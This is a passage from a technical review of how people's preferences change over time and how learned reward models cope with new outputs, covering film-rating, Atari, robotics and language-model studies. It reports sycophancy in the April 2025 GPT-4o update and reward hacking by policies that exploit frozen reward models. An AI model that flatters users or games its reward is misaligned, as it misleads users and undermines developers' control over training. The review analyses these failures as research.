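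The match between customers and films improved steadily from early 2004. Koren thinks Netflix may have got better at recommending films that suited people, which would raise ratings without any change in taste. The part of the ratings unrelated to this match jumped once, at about the same time. Netflix might have changed its star labels, for instance from "superb movie" to "loved it", but Koren couldn't confirm this.

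Taking time into account made predictions more accurate. The table shows the results for a simple version of the model that leaves out individual tastes. The error is the root mean squared error, in stars, which gives extra weight to large mistakes.

| What can change over time | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Films' popularity | 0.9771 |
| Films' popularity and customers' generosity, gradually | 0.9731 |
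| The same, plus customers' generosity on single days | 0.9605 |

About two thirds of the improvement came from the single-day effects. Koren suggests that these reflect a customer's mood, the influence of other ratings given that day, or another member of the household using the account. None of these is a lasting change in preferences. The single-day effects can't predict a customer's mood on future days, but they help keep one unusual day's ratings from distorting the model's estimate of the customer's lasting tastes.

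In the full model, accounting for time reduced the error from 0.8911 to 0.8799, or by 1.3%. That was a valuable gain in this contest, where the winning team needed almost three years to improve on Netflix's own system by 10%, according to the later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* in *Communications of the ACM*. But the full model let generosity, popularity and tastes all vary over time, so the 1.3% doesn't measure how much tastes changed.

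Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight, but predictions were most accurate when old ratings kept their full weight. Many old tastes had lasted, and even ratings based on tastes that hadn't could show which films appealed to the same people. A developer with little data per person should therefore be cautious about discarding old rankings. It may work better to keep them and include their dates in the model, though they can still mislead if preferences have reversed as sharply as in the earlier example of answers A and B.

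### Second ratings after two days

Neither log records what happened after people used an answer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested a browser extension, BITE, that did collect second ratings. Its eight users rated 71 of 182 conversations again, about 44 hours later on average. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in eight (p = 0.045). One participant said in an interview that they had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

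The 71 second ratings are not independent, because each person gave several. All 29 changes in clarity ratings were downward, which would be almost impossible by chance if they were independent, yet the reported p-value is 0.068. A standard approximation gives exactly that value for four people who all changed in the same direction. The tests therefore seem to compare people rather than conversations. This is sensible, but it means the result for trust may depend on about half a dozen participants.

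Trust was the only one of the five tested qualities with a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be 23%. Noise could also produce more falls than rises if most first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale. The study had no comparison group that gave second ratings without any related event. The researchers call the results exploratory. A sample of eight frequent AI users, doing mostly homework, can't show how often people in general change their minds.

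### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on short-term feedback, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

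OpenAI's update to GPT-4o did well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Within two days of completing the release, the company could see that something was wrong, and on 28 April it began restoring the old version. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

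This case report is useful, but it doesn't measure preference drift. OpenAI changed the model, so people were judging different answers before and after the update, and their preferences could have stayed the same. Someone can enjoy one flattering reply but dislike an assistant that flatters them all day, much as the shoppers in the hindsight experiment liked a chatbot until they learned what they had bought. The people who objected later may also be different from those who liked the model in the trial. OpenAI made several changes at once and its account doesn't quantify each one's effect, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the clicks.

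OpenAI noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That shift could make an old reward model less reliable even if nobody's preferences had changed, because few of the rankings it was trained on would come from such conversations.

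## Tests of learned rewards on trajectories nobody ranked

A reward model can misjudge a new kind of trajectory even if the people who ranked the old ones haven't changed their preferences. Researchers have studied this mostly in video games and simulated robots, where the preferences stay fixed. Often no person takes part, and a program compares trajectories by their true score. These tests therefore show how often extrapolation alone fails, and any change in preferences would add further errors.

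### Rankings from the start of training only

In the method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, someone normally compares clips of the policy's new behavior throughout training, and the reward model learns from those comparisons while the policy keeps learning. For one test, the researchers gathered comparisons only at the beginning, when the policy had learned little or nothing. A program made the comparisons, 700 for each robot task and at least 5,000 for each Atari game.

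The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that a policy gets into different situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to early behaviour captures only part of the true reward.

This could happen in Pong. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the early clips show many balls going past its paddle and hardly any going past the opponent's. Suppose the reward model learns that losing a point is worth −1 but learns nothing about winning one. An endless rally then scores 0, and so does winning 21–0. Training on this reward would not favor the win, though a person watching would prefer it.

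The researchers concluded that feedback needs to continue during training. Their standard procedure for Atari also kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would carry enough weight as the agent's behaviour changed. If the labellers' preferences had changed as well, the same rule would have removed some outdated rankings, and nobody could have told which effect had helped.

We should treat this result as historical, because the policies started from random behaviour and no penalty kept them close to the trajectories the program had compared. A language model starts out already producing fluent text, and the penalty in ordinary RLHF limits how far it moves from that starting point.

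### A reward that reached beyond its examples

Two years later, a different experiment showed that one round of rankings can be enough. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, a method that learns a reward function from a few ranked attempts at a task, all of which may be bad. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 games by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. That gives only 66 pairs. They fitted a neural network $\hat r$ by minimising

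$$ \mathcal{L}(\hat r)\;=\;-\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)}\log\sigma\big(\hat R(\tau_w)-\hat R(\tau_l)\big),\qquad \hat R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}\hat r(s) $$

where $\tau_w$ is the higher-ranked trajectory in each pair, $\tau_l$ is the lower-ranked one, and $s$ runs over the situations in a trajectory. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the rewards along each trajectory added up. To get more training data out of 12 recordings, the researchers cut them into thousands of pairs of short clips and gave each pair the order of the recordings it came from. They then trained a new policy on the finished reward function, with no further rankings.

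The researchers also asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare the same recordings. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The table gives the game score from the best of three training runs in each case.

| Game | Best ranked attempt | New policy, ranked by score | Workers' agreement with the score | New policy, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
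| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0.03 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 2.5 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

With rankings by score, the new policy beat the best attempt in seven of the eight games and more than doubled that attempt's score in four. With the workers' rankings, it beat the best attempt in five. Reporting the best of three runs inflates these figures, but luck is very unlikely to explain a sevenfold improvement in Breakout.

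For some games, the learned reward function clearly extended to situations outside the recordings. In Space Invaders, it gave its highest reward to a screen on which the player had destroyed every alien, though the player never got that far in any of the 12 recordings. Brown and colleagues also compared predicted and true scores for play much better than the ranked recordings, and the two matched well in five of the eight games.

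The new policy can score highly even when the reward function is wrong. In Q*bert, the predicted scores matched the true ones poorly. The policy won its points by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the recordings. In Pong, the reward function came to favour long games without a decisive win or loss, much as in the 2017 experiment.

### Conditions for successful extrapolation

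T-REX's ranked attempts came from many stages of an agent's training, while the clips in the 2017 test came only from the beginning. Both reward models had to score play better than anything in their data, but T-REX's data showed what improvement looked like because it included bad, less bad and mediocre play. The range of the ranked trajectories mattered at least as much as when the researchers collected them.

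The way Brown and colleagues paired clips from two Atari recordings also helped. The clip from the better recording never started earlier in the game than the clip from the worse one. They note that this encourages reward functions that rise as the game progresses. That assumption suits Breakout, where the aim is to keep removing bricks, but it would suit a cooking assistant less well, because a recipe with more steps isn't necessarily better.

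T-REX did poorly in games that combine a maze with several aims. In Hero, where players have to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies, its policy scored nothing. When T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, its policies beat the best human in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Ms Pacman or Montezuma's Revenge, which also involve mazes and competing aims. With simulated robots, T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, a four-legged robot walked only 7.3 units, compared with 54.6 in the best attempt.

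The accuracy of the rankings predicted surprisingly poorly the games in which extrapolation succeeded. It succeeded in Beam Rider, where workers agreed with the score on 63% of pairs, but failed in Pong, where they agreed on 80%. In tests with a one-legged robot, the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring attempts in the ranking and found that T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of pairs.

This tolerance doesn't extend to changes in preference. Random swaps between neighbours mostly misorder attempts of similar quality, and the errors have no consistent bias. If people stopped caring about speed and started caring about safety, the outdated pairs would all be wrong in favour of speed, and the network would learn that bias. Good extrapolation could make this worse by carrying the outdated preference further, as with Ana's eight paragraphs of background.

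*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes a method that chooses which comparisons to ask for from existing recordings of related tasks, then trains the policy on those recordings alone. The agents learned some tasks that the recordings didn't explicitly show. The researchers selected benchmarks that suited reward learning and added some of their own, so the result doesn't show how often the method would work on tasks in general.

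### Training a new policy on a finished reward model

Developers may want to reuse a reward model to train a new policy, for example because they have a better training algorithm. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games. They took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and used it to train another agent from scratch. These reward models had learned from up to 6,800 comparisons collected throughout training, so the comparisons covered skilled play as well as unskilled early play.

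The new agent did not do significantly better than the original one in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising during training while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. Such exploits rarely lasted when the policy and the reward model learned together, because once the agent used one often, it appeared in the clips for comparison and the labels corrected the reward model. The researchers found lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

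In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes in simpler environments. One was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot should run as fast as possible. They trained each reward model on 2,000 comparisons, which a program answered according to the true reward, with Bradley-Terry noise. They varied only how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new policies on each finished reward model.

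As training lengthened from 1 million to 8 million steps, the original policies improved but the new policies got worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that with longer training, most of the clips compared show good running, because the original policy soon runs well. The reward model learns to tell good running from excellent running, but little about how to get up and start. A new policy begins by flailing on the ground, where the reward model has almost no data.

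In HalfCheetah, the comparisons mostly covered skilled behavior, but the new policy started out unskilled. This is the reverse of the failure in Pong, where the policy improved beyond the unskilled play that the comparisons covered. If a developer keeps only the latest comparisons, the reward model may stay accurate for the current policy but become useless for training the next one.

A second environment, a 20-by-20 grid, shows how an exploit can arise where there are no data. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms. The agent earns reward for staying in the inside room, so the original policy rarely visits the outside one. A single neural network wrongly gave some outside cells high rewards. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did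 at least as well as its original.

Averaging helps because optimizing a policy for the highest reward favors cells with large positive errors. Suppose a network's errors on 200 outside cells are independent and normally distributed around zero. The largest error will average about 2.7 standard deviations. Averaging five networks with independent errors divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt5$, so the largest error falls to about 1.2 of the original standard deviations. If the inside room has a higher reward than that, the policy stays there.

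Averaging the networks' rewards won't correct an outdated preference, because networks fitted to the same old rankings will all share it. Averaging may also hide disagreements between the networks, which would show the developer where data are missing. Checking for disagreement won't reveal the outdated preference either, since the networks agree on it.

McKinney and colleagues plot their results without giving an overall failure rate, but the new policies did not always fail. In a smaller grid with a reward in one corner, they did slightly better than the originals. With more training, the learned reward in that grid moved further from the true one by a standard measure of distance between reward functions, yet the policies did not get significantly worse. We therefore can't tell how much worse a policy will be from the change in its reward function, whether that change comes from poor fitting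 or from drift.

### From games to language models

All these environments are simple, and their networks are tiny by current standards. Language models have shown the same kind of failure, even though a reward model built on a large one starts with far more general knowledge, which should help it judge unfamiliar answers. McKinney and colleagues cite two earlier studies with human judgments. One found that language models could learn to exploit a reward model if they trained against it for too long. The other found that a reward model predicted people's choices less accurately among answers it scored highly, which are the answers that training pushes a policy towards.

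Learned rewards can be wrong about outputs unlike those people ranked, and developers have dealt with this mainly by collecting more comparisons as the model changes. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 (2023) in 14 stages, much as earlier researchers kept collecting feedback while training Atari agents. But people's preferences may also change between the first stage and the last. If a reward model from the first stage predicts the last stage's choices badly, the developer can't tell whether the cause is different answers or different preferences. Asking the later labellers to rank some of the first stage's answers again would help to separate the two.

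In the PRISM-X comparison, the most recent relevant evidence, models tuned on old ratings kept some advantage over the untuned model. Those models were small, so the result doesn't show how accurately an old reward model would judge the best answers of 2026. Extrapolation from old rankings clearly can work, but success or failure on one kind of answer is weak evidence about another kind.

### What a ranking of two clips expresses

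So far we have assumed that people compare clips by adding up the reward in each. If they don't, a reward model can fit every ranking and still be wrong about longer trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues compared this assumption with judging by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, propose a third account. People add the reward in the clip to the reward they expect after it ends:

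$$ \text{score}\;=\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\;+\;V(s_T) $$

Here $r$ is the reward for each step, $s_T$ is the situation at the end of the clip, and $V$ is what the person believes, perhaps wrongly, will follow from there. Reinforcement learning researchers call this sum the bootstrapped return.

In their example, somebody wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps to the right, towards the treasure. The rewards total −1 for A and −2 for B, so someone who only adds up rewards prefers A. Most people would want to know what lies to the left before choosing.

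Suppose the person thinks the left edge is a dead end worth 2 and the end of clip B is worth 6. A scores 1 and B scores 4, so under Bradley-Terry the person chooses B 95% of the time. Later, the person learns that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure. The left edge is now worth 8, so A scores 7 while B still scores 4, and the person chooses A 95% of the time. The ranking has reversed, even though the person wants the treasure and minds each step as much as before.

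A developer who assumes that people add up the reward in each clip will see preference drift here, while one who fits $r$ and $V$ separately will see the same reward and a new belief. On new trajectories, the first developer's reward model would now score going left higher in general, even in a grid where the left edge really is a dead end. The second developer could keep $r$ and let the policy learn where the edges lead.

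Judging by regret also handles mistaken beliefs badly. Suppose the person believes there is a shortcut, but there isn't. An agent that knows the grid and assumes the person does too can explain a preference for going left only by inferring a large reward at the left edge, so it would head for the dead end.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that fitting $r$ and $V$ together recovers a reward function that ranks long futures correctly, even if the person's beliefs are wrong. Their two main assumptions are that some reward function describes what the person wants in the long run, and that the person's rankings of clips follow from some consistent picture of what happens next. In that picture, a clip can affect the future only temporarily, which excludes irreversible steps such as deleting someone's only copy of a file.

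They also simulated two people with the same goal in a grid of 25 cells. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and the other didn't. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a lot for such a small grid. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same place, because $V(s_T)$ is then the same for both and cancels.

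A developer could examine a changed ranking by asking people, on two dates, to compare some clips that end in the same situation and some that don't. If only the rankings of clips with different endings change, a new belief about the future is the likelier cause. If the rankings of clips with the same ending also change by more than noise, people probably value the steps themselves differently. No experiment with real people has tested this yet, and the method would be hard to apply to chatbots because two answers rarely leave a conversation in the same situation.

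There is some evidence that people look ahead even when researchers tell them not to. Christiano and colleagues instructed contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. In the racing game Enduro, the contractors still tended to reward any progress towards overtaking a car. This helped the agent, which otherwise struggled to discover overtaking by chance.

In other games, the same habit did harm. The human labellers in the study by Ibarz and colleagues preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but the learned reward led the agent to repeat fruitless behaviour instead of exploring. The labellers probably valued a step because it led towards something, while the reward model credited the step itself, so the agent could collect the reward repeatedly without reaching anything. The labellers' preferences hadn't changed, but the reward model couldn't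 represent what their rankings meant.

### Old and new preferences, ranked and unranked trajectories

We can sort the human evidence by whether people made their choices at the time of the original rankings or later, and by whether the trajectories resemble the ranked ones.

| | Trajectories that people ranked, or similar ones | Trajectories unlike those |
|---|---|---|
| **Old preferences** | Tested often. Researchers fit a model to most of the choices and predict the rest. | Tested in part. Atari policies learned from workers' rankings beat the best attempt in five of eight games, but the game score judged them, not the workers. |
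| **New preferences** | Tested over days. People repeated kidney choices and comparisons of chatbot answers, and models fitted to one session predicted later ones. | Barely tested. PRISM-X participants judged new answers from models tuned on ratings almost two years old, with no model tuned on new ratings for comparison. |

In the tests over days, noise could explain most of the changed answers, though in the kidney study the prediction error for the least stable people rose somewhat over time. There is no comparable test in which people ranked the same chatbot answers again after a year or more.

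The bottom-right cell matters most to a developer who uses an old reward model on a new policy, but we can't estimate it by adding the drops in accuracy from the other cells. Suppose a reward model predicts 75% of people's original choices between familiar answers and 70% between unfamiliar ones. A year later, it predicts 72% of their choices between the familiar answers. Adding the 5-point drop for unfamiliar answers to the 3-point drop after a year suggests 67% for new choices between unfamiliar answers. But the true figure could be 58%, because under the linear theory, a change in preferences can cause larger errors further from the ranked trajectories. This can happen even when the order of the old answers stays the same, as it did in Ana's case.

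To measure all four cells, a developer would have to plan ahead. At the start, people would rank some deliberately unusual answers, such as very long ones or ones from a different model, and the developer would keep those rankings out of the training data. A year later, the same people would rank both sets again, with some pairs repeated in each session to measure noise. The developer can't fill in the top-right cell afterwards, because nobody can reliably say how they would have ranked those answers a year earlier.

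## Simulated drift and the training methods tested on it

Without such long-term tests with people, researchers who design training methods for preference drift usually simulate it. They change the labels in a dataset partway through, then check which method learns the later labels best. This lets them know exactly when the preferences changed and by how much. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) did this with a language model in *Right Now, Wrong Then* and introduced a form of DPO that gives older comparisons less weight.

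### Comparisons that lose weight with age

Their method starts from a Bradley-Terry model in which rewards depend on time. The chance that people prefer A to B in period $t$ is

$$ P_t(A \succ B)\;=\;\sigma\big(r_t(A)-r_t(B)\big) $$

In the earlier example of answers A and B, the reward gap can therefore be +1.39 before the change and −0.85 after it. Tian and colleagues trace the model to Fahrmeir and Tutz, who applied it to sports match results in 1994, and note that in 2011 McHale and Morton used weights that decay exponentially with age.

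Son and colleagues use the same kind of weights. Write $T$ for the present period and $t_i$ for the period of comparison $i$. The reward model minimises

$$ \mathcal{L}(r)\;=\;-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big) $$

where the discount $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. A comparison from the latest period counts in full, one from the period before counts $\gamma$, one from the period before that counts $\gamma^2$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes the ordinary one. NS-DPO, short for non-stationary DPO, puts DPO's $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward.

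The model allows a different reward function in every period, but training estimates only the current one. Old comparisons serve as approximate evidence of current preferences, on the assumption that the older a comparison is, the less accurately it reflects them.

Suppose a developer collects the same number of comparisons in each of 100 periods, and preferences change abruptly with 20 periods left. Without a discount, new comparisons have 20% of the total weight. With a discount of 0.95, their weights add up to

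$$ \frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95}\;=\;12.8 $$

and the weights of all 100 periods add up to 19.9, so the new comparisons have about 65% of the total. That is just above the 60% needed to get the order of A and B right.

The weighting makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the developer's 100 periods of data give only as much precision as 38.5 equally weighted periods.

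A simpler method is a sliding window, which keeps the latest periods at full weight and drops everything older. The table compares the two methods on answers A and B, whose true gap is now −0.85.

| Weighting | Share of weight on new comparisons | Fitted gap | Effective sample, in periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 20% | +0.85 | 100 |
| Discount of 0.95 | 65% | −0.09 | 38.5 |
| Discount of 0.9 | 88% | −0.57 | 19 |
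| Window of 38 periods | 53% | +0.15 | 38 |
| Window of 20 periods | 100% | −0.85 | 20 |

A window of exactly the right width gives a better estimate than a discount with a similar effective sample size. But a window that is too wide still gets the order wrong, and the developer needs to know when preferences changed to choose the right width. A discount depends less on knowing this. With a discount of 0.95, the fit puts B first within 18 periods of the change, however long the developer had been collecting data before it. Without a discount, it would take more than 120 periods of new data to outweigh 80 periods of old data.

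### How much drift the theory allows

Son and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a policy trained this way can do. They measure its regret, which is the average reward it loses, by present preferences, compared with the best policy. Their proof covers policies that depend on a fixed set of features through linear weights. Write $\theta_t$ for the weights of the best policy in period $t$. The proof allows the weights to move in any way, as long as the total distance stays within a budget:

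$$ \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rVert\;\le\;B_T $$

If these were Ana's weights, her change from (1, 1) to (1, −0.5) would use 1.5 of the budget, whether it happened overnight or over a year. The proof also requires some comparisons in every period and a starting model whose answers vary in every feature direction. Ana's three ranked recipes don't meet the second condition, and discounting old comparisons of those recipes would not reveal her new dislike of background.

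With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons, the regret is at most of the order of

$$ d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4} $$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Standard methods for fixed rewards achieve $n^{-1/2}$. Halving the limit therefore takes 16 times as much data with drift, but only four times as much without it.

More data may not help if preferences keep moving. In this theory, each period supplies a similar number of comparisons, so the total number of comparisons grows with the number of periods. If preferences move at a steady pace, the total drift $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the limit rises as $n^{1/4}$. The limit falls only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, for instance if preferences changed once and then settled.

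The developer also has to know the budget to set the discount used in the theorem, $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$. In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, Son and colleagues say the exact nature of the drift is unknown in their setting. Its timing and direction can be unknown, but the theorem requires a known limit on its size. Researchers have removed this requirement in a related problem, where a system repeatedly chooses an action and observes the reward. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) credits Wei and Luo with a 2021 method that does nearly as well as possible without knowing the amount of drift beforehand.

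### Tests with invented drift

The first experiment by Son and colleagues used an artificial problem with eight weights, 100 periods and 20 comparisons per period. Preferences stayed fixed for the first third of the periods, rotated gradually during the second, then stayed fixed for the last. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting preferences in period 101. NS-DPO got more than 80% of the test comparisons right with any discount from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the value of about 0.94 given by the theorem's formula.

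Sliding windows eventually did about as well as NS-DPO if they covered only periods after the drift had stopped. The best width was 33 periods, almost exactly the length of that stretch. Wider windows did worse. A window of 10 periods reached similar accuracy but took longer to train.

This problem may make the data lost to discounting seem less important than it is. A discount of 0.5 leaves an effective sample of only three periods, or 60 comparisons, which is enough to fit eight weights but would be far too few for a language model.

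The other experiments trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model that Meta released in 2023, on 10,000 to 15,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. Son and colleagues measured how often each trained model's implicit reward ranked two test answers in line with the last period's preferences.

| Simulated change | How the researchers made it | NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
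| Abrupt | Labelled old comparisons with one reward model and new ones with another, or switched from a score for helpfulness to a score for safety | Up to 20 points, when the change came late and affected most comparisons |
| Gradual, in scores | Moved from the helpfulness score to the safety score | More than 10 points |
| Gradual, in survey answers | Moved from American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones | Nearly 10 points |
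| None | Used one reward model throughout | None |

In the gradual test with scores, the labels were meant to follow helpfulness for the first third of the periods, shift steadily towards safety during the second third and follow safety for the rest. The paper's formula appears to have the two weights swapped in the middle third. As printed, it would make preferences jump to safety, drift back to helpfulness and then jump to safety again.

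In the survey test, Son and colleagues also tried adding the time period to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO. In principle, the model could then learn how preferences varied by period, without any of the data being given less weight. But accuracy hardly improved, perhaps because the test period never appeared in training.

### Whether people drift like this

The results show that discounting can recover recent preferences when they differ sharply from older ones, but not how often people's preferences change this much. Son and colleagues did not observe anyone's preferences changing. They simulated change using disagreements between two reward models with different training, and differences between the survey answers of Americans and Germans.

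The simulated changes were also very large. In the first abrupt test, the researchers varied the share of reversed comparisons from 50% to 100%, and NS-DPO did no better than ordinary DPO when the share was 70% or less. In the second, the smallest share was 70%. In the studies of repeated human choices, two answers by the same person differed at most 32% of the time. Those studies lasted days or months rather than years, but a developer would need strong evidence before assuming that 70% of old rankings had reversed.

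For the test that switched from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the date of the change, $t_{cp}$:

$$ \gamma\;=\;1-\frac{\log 100}{100-t_{cp}} $$

With 20 periods of new data, this gives about 0.76. The old comparisons then have less than 1% of the total weight, compared with 35% at a discount of 0.95. A developer who didn't know the date could not choose the discount this way. The other language-model tests, on survey answers and on switching between reward models, are fairer in this respect because they used 0.95 throughout.

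The accuracies are also modest. In the survey test, NS-DPO got more than 60% of test comparisons right and ordinary DPO about 55%, where guessing would get 50%. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because the researchers drew labels at random from the survey proportions. For the test with two reward models, they report only that NS-DPO stayed above 50%. The test questions were new, but the answers came from the same datasets as the training answers, so the experiments don't test how discounting affects rewards for unusual answers. The researchers also didn't have anyone judge what the trained models wrote.

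Koren's model of film ratings, by contrast, predicted real people's ratings best when old ratings kept their full weight, but it also accounted for time in other ways. NS-DPO accounts for time only by giving old comparisons less weight, regardless of which preferences they reflect. If people have changed their minds about long answers but still want correct ones, it discounts good evidence about correctness along with outdated evidence about length.

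Discounting also assumes that the latest answers are the right ones to follow, but they could reflect a passing mood, tired labellers or a badly worded new instruction. Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not neutral about which preferences to follow. Using Carroll and colleagues' terms, they liken it to privileged reward, because it treats present preferences as the correct ones, and to initial reward, because the model goes out of date once training ends, leaving future users with one trained on their past preferences.

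### A separate reward function for each mood

The latest rankings are a poor guide if preferences change back and forth. Somebody who drives politely on a quiet road may become aggressive after another car cuts in, then calm down again. A method from 2019 tries to learn this pattern. Basu, Bıyık and colleagues, in *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries*, gave a driver one reward function for each of two moods and a rule for moving between them. If both moods are equally easy to reach, the chance that the driver will be in mood $m$ next is

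$$ P(m)\;=\;\frac{e^{\beta_m\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{e^{\beta_1\cdot\phi(\xi)}+e^{\beta_2\cdot\phi(\xi)}} $$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ describes what just happened on the road, and $\beta_m$ measures how strongly each feature of those events favours mood $m$. If being cut off makes the competitive mood's score higher than the cooperative mood's by 1, the driver will be competitive in the next comparison 73% of the time.

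With ordinary comparisons, a driver who lets one car merge and blocks the next would seem inconsistent. Basu and colleagues instead link the comparisons in a chain. A short clip first sets the driver's mood. The driver then chooses between two ways the clip could continue, and the next comparison starts from the end of the chosen one. The order of the answers can show how an experience changed what the driver wanted.

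With simulated drivers, the method recovered both reward functions, even when the answers were noisy, though the rule for switching took longer to learn. In a study with 10 people, participants preferred rides based on the learned rewards to rides based on altered versions, so the method had learned something about their tastes. But the two reward functions it learned for each person were nearly the same, with average rewards only 6% to 12% apart, and people's ratings did not depend significantly on their mood. Basu and colleagues suggest that legal driving leaves little room for different preferences, and that a simulation may not make people angry enough to drive differently.

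The developer of a cooking assistant may not need to model hidden moods. If Ana says she is in a hurry, the assistant can use that directly, as in the formula that included whether she was short of time. Basu and colleagues' approach is more useful when nobody can record the circumstance, but it requires a new kind of question, and old rankings of unrelated pairs would not provide the chains it needs.

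### Inferring preferences from a few fresh choices

A developer could also keep the model fixed and ask each person for a few new comparisons. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* trained models on many people's choices, then gave them 4 to 16 examples from a new person. The models had to predict that person's next choice from the examples, without further training.

They prove that their simplest model can remain wrong about a new person even with unlimited examples, if the examples record only which option the person chose. This is because the chance of choosing the better option levels off as the preference gets stronger. When the reward gap triples from 1 to 3, that chance rises only from 73% to 95%, and the model cannot correct for this leveling off.

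Their solution is to record how long people take. In a common model of decision-making, people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, so they decide faster when one option is much better. If $z$ is +1 when the person chooses A and −1 when they choose B, and $t$ is the response time, then

$$ r(A)-r(B)\;=\;\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]} $$

With a gap of 1, the average of $z$ is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units. With a gap of 3, the averages are 0.91 and 0.15. In both cases, half the ratio of average $z$ to average time equals the gap.

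The paper calls adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, but its proof covers only a single-layer model with simplified attention. Under the Bradley-Terry model, enough varied choices determine the reward function, and a developer can recover it by fitting the new person's choices directly. The result is better evidence against adapting without this fitting than against learning from choices.

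The experiments below used GPT-2. In the second one, 42 people chose between pairs of foods, and the researchers held out some participants as the new group.

| Data | Examples include | Accuracy, familiar kind of person | Accuracy, new kind of person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choices | Choices only | 92.5% | 69.4% |
| Simulated choices | Choices and response times | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, 16 examples | Choices only | 67.5% | 63.1% |
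| Food choices, 16 examples | Choices and response times | 71.0% | 70.5% |

Response times helped in both cases, though much less with real people. The new group consisted of different people, so the test is relevant when Ben replaces Ana, but it doesn't show how well the model would follow Ana as she changed. Response times would also be harder to interpret for chatbot answers, where a labeller may take longer because one answer is two pages long. The researchers acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably.

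Language models may also keep using old preferences when newer ones are available to them. *HorizonBench* tested 25 models on long histories in which some of a user's preferences changed. All 25 were less accurate on the changed preferences than on the unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 points. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, and 31.1% of its wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with the 25% expected from choosing randomly among the four wrong options. Later models may do better.

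### Retraining on new rankings

Some developers collect new rankings and retrain repeatedly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta made 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and September 2025. Each time, it sampled recent conversations, had annotators rank possible replies, trained new Bradley-Terry reward models and used them to train the next version.

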